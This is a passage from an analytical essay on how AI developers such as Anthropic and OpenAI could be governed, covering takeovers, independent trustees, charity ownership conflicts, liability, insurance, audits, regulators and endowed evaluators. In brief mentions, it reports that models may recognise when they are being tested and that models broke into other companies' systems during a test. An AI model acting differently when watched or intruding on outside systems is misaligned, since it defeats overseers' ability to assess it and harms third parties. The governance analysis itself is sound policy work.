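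Takeovers create a related problem, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called "amoral drift". A company that gives up profit for ethical reasons earns less for its shareholders than it could. A bidder who plans to drop the ethical policy can therefore offer more than the market price, and each small shareholder may accept because refusing alone would not stop the takeover. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to Anthropic and OpenAI.

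Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said in an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News that even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Elon Musk, they could not properly have refused an offer so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to refuse such an offer, and they are more likely to do so if an independent body appoints them.

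### Lost discipline and entrenched insiders

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that this kind of protection can hurt both investors and the mission. In the abstract of their paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, posted by LexBlog, they call the people who can override investors "self-appointed mission guardians". Their main precedent is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the American ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let a self-perpetuating group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission.

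In 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and state pension funds sold Unilever stock, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors had a similar result in 2023, when Sam Altman returned and the directors most concerned with safety left.

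Two failures are weak evidence, and the financial damage at Unilever is hard to attribute to a single cause. Its market value fell by $20 to $26 billion in the months after the announcement, but investors also disliked its bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in January 2022. An AI safety halt also differs from a boycott because it can succeed even if it lasts only until the tests are finished. Still, the cases suggest that guardians who enter a dispute they cannot win may lose the power to intervene later.

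Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because he understood that a large majority of investors could end the trust, which would keep the trustees from going too far. He said this in June 2026, before the prospectus became public. The override described since then appears to belong to the founders and employees. If so, outside investors cannot use it to restrain the trustees without those insiders' support.

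Some investors may also want more caution than a founder does. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy, for example, would lose far more from an AI disaster than its stake in one developer is worth. Gill Whitehead of the Oxford Internet Institute criticised the founder-controlled listings of 2026 partly for silencing such investors. In *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, she rejects the idea that individual judgement is an adequate last line of defence.

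A reasonable compromise is to protect a narrow power instead of the whole company. An independent committee could have the right to delay a model for, say, 90 days at a time, provided it published its reasons. Investors would keep their usual influence over budgets, pay and the response to poor management. Delaying a model by mistake would lose some revenue, which is less serious than a mistaken release that might be impossible to reverse. This would not satisfy investors who lose billions from a needless delay, but insiders would have much less protection from being held accountable.

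### Trustees who learn too late

Part-time trustees depend on what managers tell them, and outsiders know even less. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it does not have to publish much.

Anthropic usually buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so by the time a model is ready for release, the company has already committed the money it expects the model to earn. This makes oversight harder, because trustees who see only the final safety report must either approve the model or disrupt those plans. They could intervene with less disruption if they saw the training plan before managers signed the contracts.

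Trustees can hire technical staff who work for them and not for the managers. This helps only to the extent that anyone can measure the danger. Anthropic told investors that models may recognise when someone is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Independence does not solve that problem, although independent staff may be more willing to say that a test result is inconclusive.

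### Rivals that carry on

If ten developers each contribute equally to a risk and one stops, the risk falls by at most a tenth. It may rise if customers move to a less careful rival. This is one reason developers prefer collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic supported the idea of a slowdown, provided that developers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that competition from open Chinese models might lead American developers to reconsider some of their restrictions.

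But some risks do not depend on what rivals do. When a developer's models break into other companies' systems during a test, stopping the test prevents further damage. A developer that pauses until it has fixed a specific fault may also fall only slightly behind its competitors.

Insulation could also help developers act collectively. An agreement to slow down is hard to keep if investors can replace any board that honours it while other developers cheat. A protected board can more credibly promise to keep its side. But this only matters once there is an agreement. Until then, the objection is a strong argument against a long pause by a single developer.

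### Pressure from staff and governments

OpenAI's board was protected from investors in 2023, but not from pressure by its employees. A developer could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to pay staff extra if a halt holds down the share price. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi, so paying each of them $500,000 would cost $2.65 billion, about 2 per cent of the cash it held in June. Some employees have far more than that at stake, and money may not persuade those who think the halt is a mistake.

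A financial reserve offers less protection against governments. It can replace the income from a lost contract, but it cannot remove a sanction or make an agency grant a permit. Officials may also resist a halt to development for economic reasons. Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* cites Goldman Sachs' estimate that AI investment accounts for half the growth in S&P 500 earnings per share. A halt that threatened suppliers' orders and people's pensions would quickly become a political issue.

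These pressures limit what insulation can achieve, but they aren't a good argument against it, because a board can hold out longer against two sources of pressure than against three.

### A charity that loses money when it orders a halt

A charity that owns stock in the developer it supervises has a direct conflict of interest. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation held about $140 billion of equity in OpenAI at the end of 2025, so a halt that lowered the company's value by 10 per cent would cost the Foundation $14 billion, or 14 times the grants it promised for the following year. Its directors would not lose money themselves, but they might reasonably think of the health research that the money could have paid for. Swedish towns similarly had in mind that profits from spirits kept local taxes down.

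The conflict may be smaller than these figures suggest. A fall in the share price does not stop this year's grants, and a halt that prevents a disaster protects the charity's investment as well as the public. But the loss from a halt would be immediate and visible, and nobody could prove that the halt had prevented a disaster.

The charity could keep the stock that gives it control and gradually sell the rest. It would need to set the schedule well in advance, because selling just before it ordered an unannounced halt would look like insider trading. If it sold equal amounts each year for ten years, its financial exposure would be greatest in the early years, which is a problem if the most dangerous models arrive soon.

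Anthropic avoids the conflict by keeping control and charitable money apart, since its trust has no financial stake. Fried emphasises the opposite problem this creates, which is that trustees who have no money in the company may be too quick to sacrifice other people's. For a product that could cause irreversible harm, this seems the better risk to take, provided the trustees' powers are narrow and they have to explain how they used them.

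### Liability and insurance

If a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, its shareholders would have their own reasons to want caution, and it would need less insulation from them. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that people could sue over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A coalition of advocacy groups has already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

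Liability works well for harms a company can afford to pay for, such as a fraud or a system failure, but badly for the largest ones. In the example of the $50 trillion disaster, a court could take the whole company and still recover only 4 per cent of the damage. Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to such a disaster. Developers would then pay for taking the risk even if no disaster happened, although courts would have to estimate how close each case had come to one.

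If AI developers had to carry insurance, their insurers would lose money by underestimating the danger, so they might demand tests before covering a model. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. American law deals with a similar difficulty in nuclear power by requiring each reactor site to carry about $500 million of insurance and making all operators contribute after a larger accident, up to roughly $16 billion in total. This shared pool gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety, but the public bears any losses above the cap.

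### Audits and regulators

BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* argues that AI companies structured as public benefit corporations should face independent audits of their safety and social effects, just as public companies must have their accounts audited. These audits would give trustees, insurers and the public some of the information they lack, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason not to offend it. Gadinis expects the listing itself to help, because investors will ask questions and the company will want to answer, but investors mostly ask about what affects the share price.

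After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress set up a board to inspect auditors and funded it with a fee on listed companies. A similar fee could fund AI auditors without letting any one developer choose them, but it would not protect the auditors from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision to abolish the accounting board, although the provision did not become law.

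A regulator with the power to halt training or releases could stop every developer in the country at once, which no trust can do. That answers much of the objection about rivals, although not for developers abroad. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* doubts that revoking a licence would affect the decision to start the next training run. A law could control that decision by requiring permission before any run above a certain size.

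The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used such a power in March 2019, when it grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. It kept the aircraft out of service in the United States until late 2020, despite the cost to Boeing. But the FAA acted after many other countries had done so. A regulator can also depend on a company for knowledge without depending on it for money, and the FAA had earlier left much of the aircraft's safety approval to Boeing's own employees.

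Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, stresses the "enduring importance of external regulation" of how companies use AI and warns against letting companies undermine it. His point is persuasive for risks to people outside the company. But regulation alone is a poor substitute for insulation if the government itself wants the dangerous product. For example, a regulator under the president's control might not have supported Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on autonomous weapons. If there is both a protected board and an independent regulator, either can still refuse when the other gives in.

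### Evaluators with their own money

Anthropic has said it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. Embedded evaluators can see training as it happens, so they could warn trustees months before a release. But the developer can usually end the arrangement, which gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism. If the developer also pays them, they have a second reason. A contract should therefore give them access for several years and let them report directly to the trust or a regulator without the managers' permission.

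An endowment could remove the dependence on fees. Consider an evaluator with 150 staff who cost $400,000 each on average, or $60 million a year, plus $30 million for computing and offices. At a payout rate of 4.5 per cent it would need:

$90 million / 0.045 = $2 billion

That is less than a seven-hundredth of the endowment needed to cover Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027, and about 3 per cent of the value of its Public Benefit Fund at the offer price. The money needed to endow one developer could endow hundreds of organisations that check developers.

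The evaluator's costs may also grow faster than its fund, since larger models need more computing to test. If costs rose by 15 per cent a year and the fund earned 7 per cent, the $2 billion would eventually run out. At the same rates, a donor could instead give about $1.2 billion to be spent entirely over ten years, covering annual costs that start at $90 million. This may suit evaluators better than a permanent endowment if the next decade is the most dangerous one.

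The gift should be cash, or stock that the evaluator sells immediately. If the evaluator kept a developer's shares, it would lose money whenever it published bad news about that developer. The evaluator's board should choose its own successors, or an outside body should, so that the donor cannot use appointments to regain influence.

Money would let the evaluator publish an unwelcome report without worrying about next year's budget, but it would not give the evaluator access to the models or the power to stop one it thought was dangerous.
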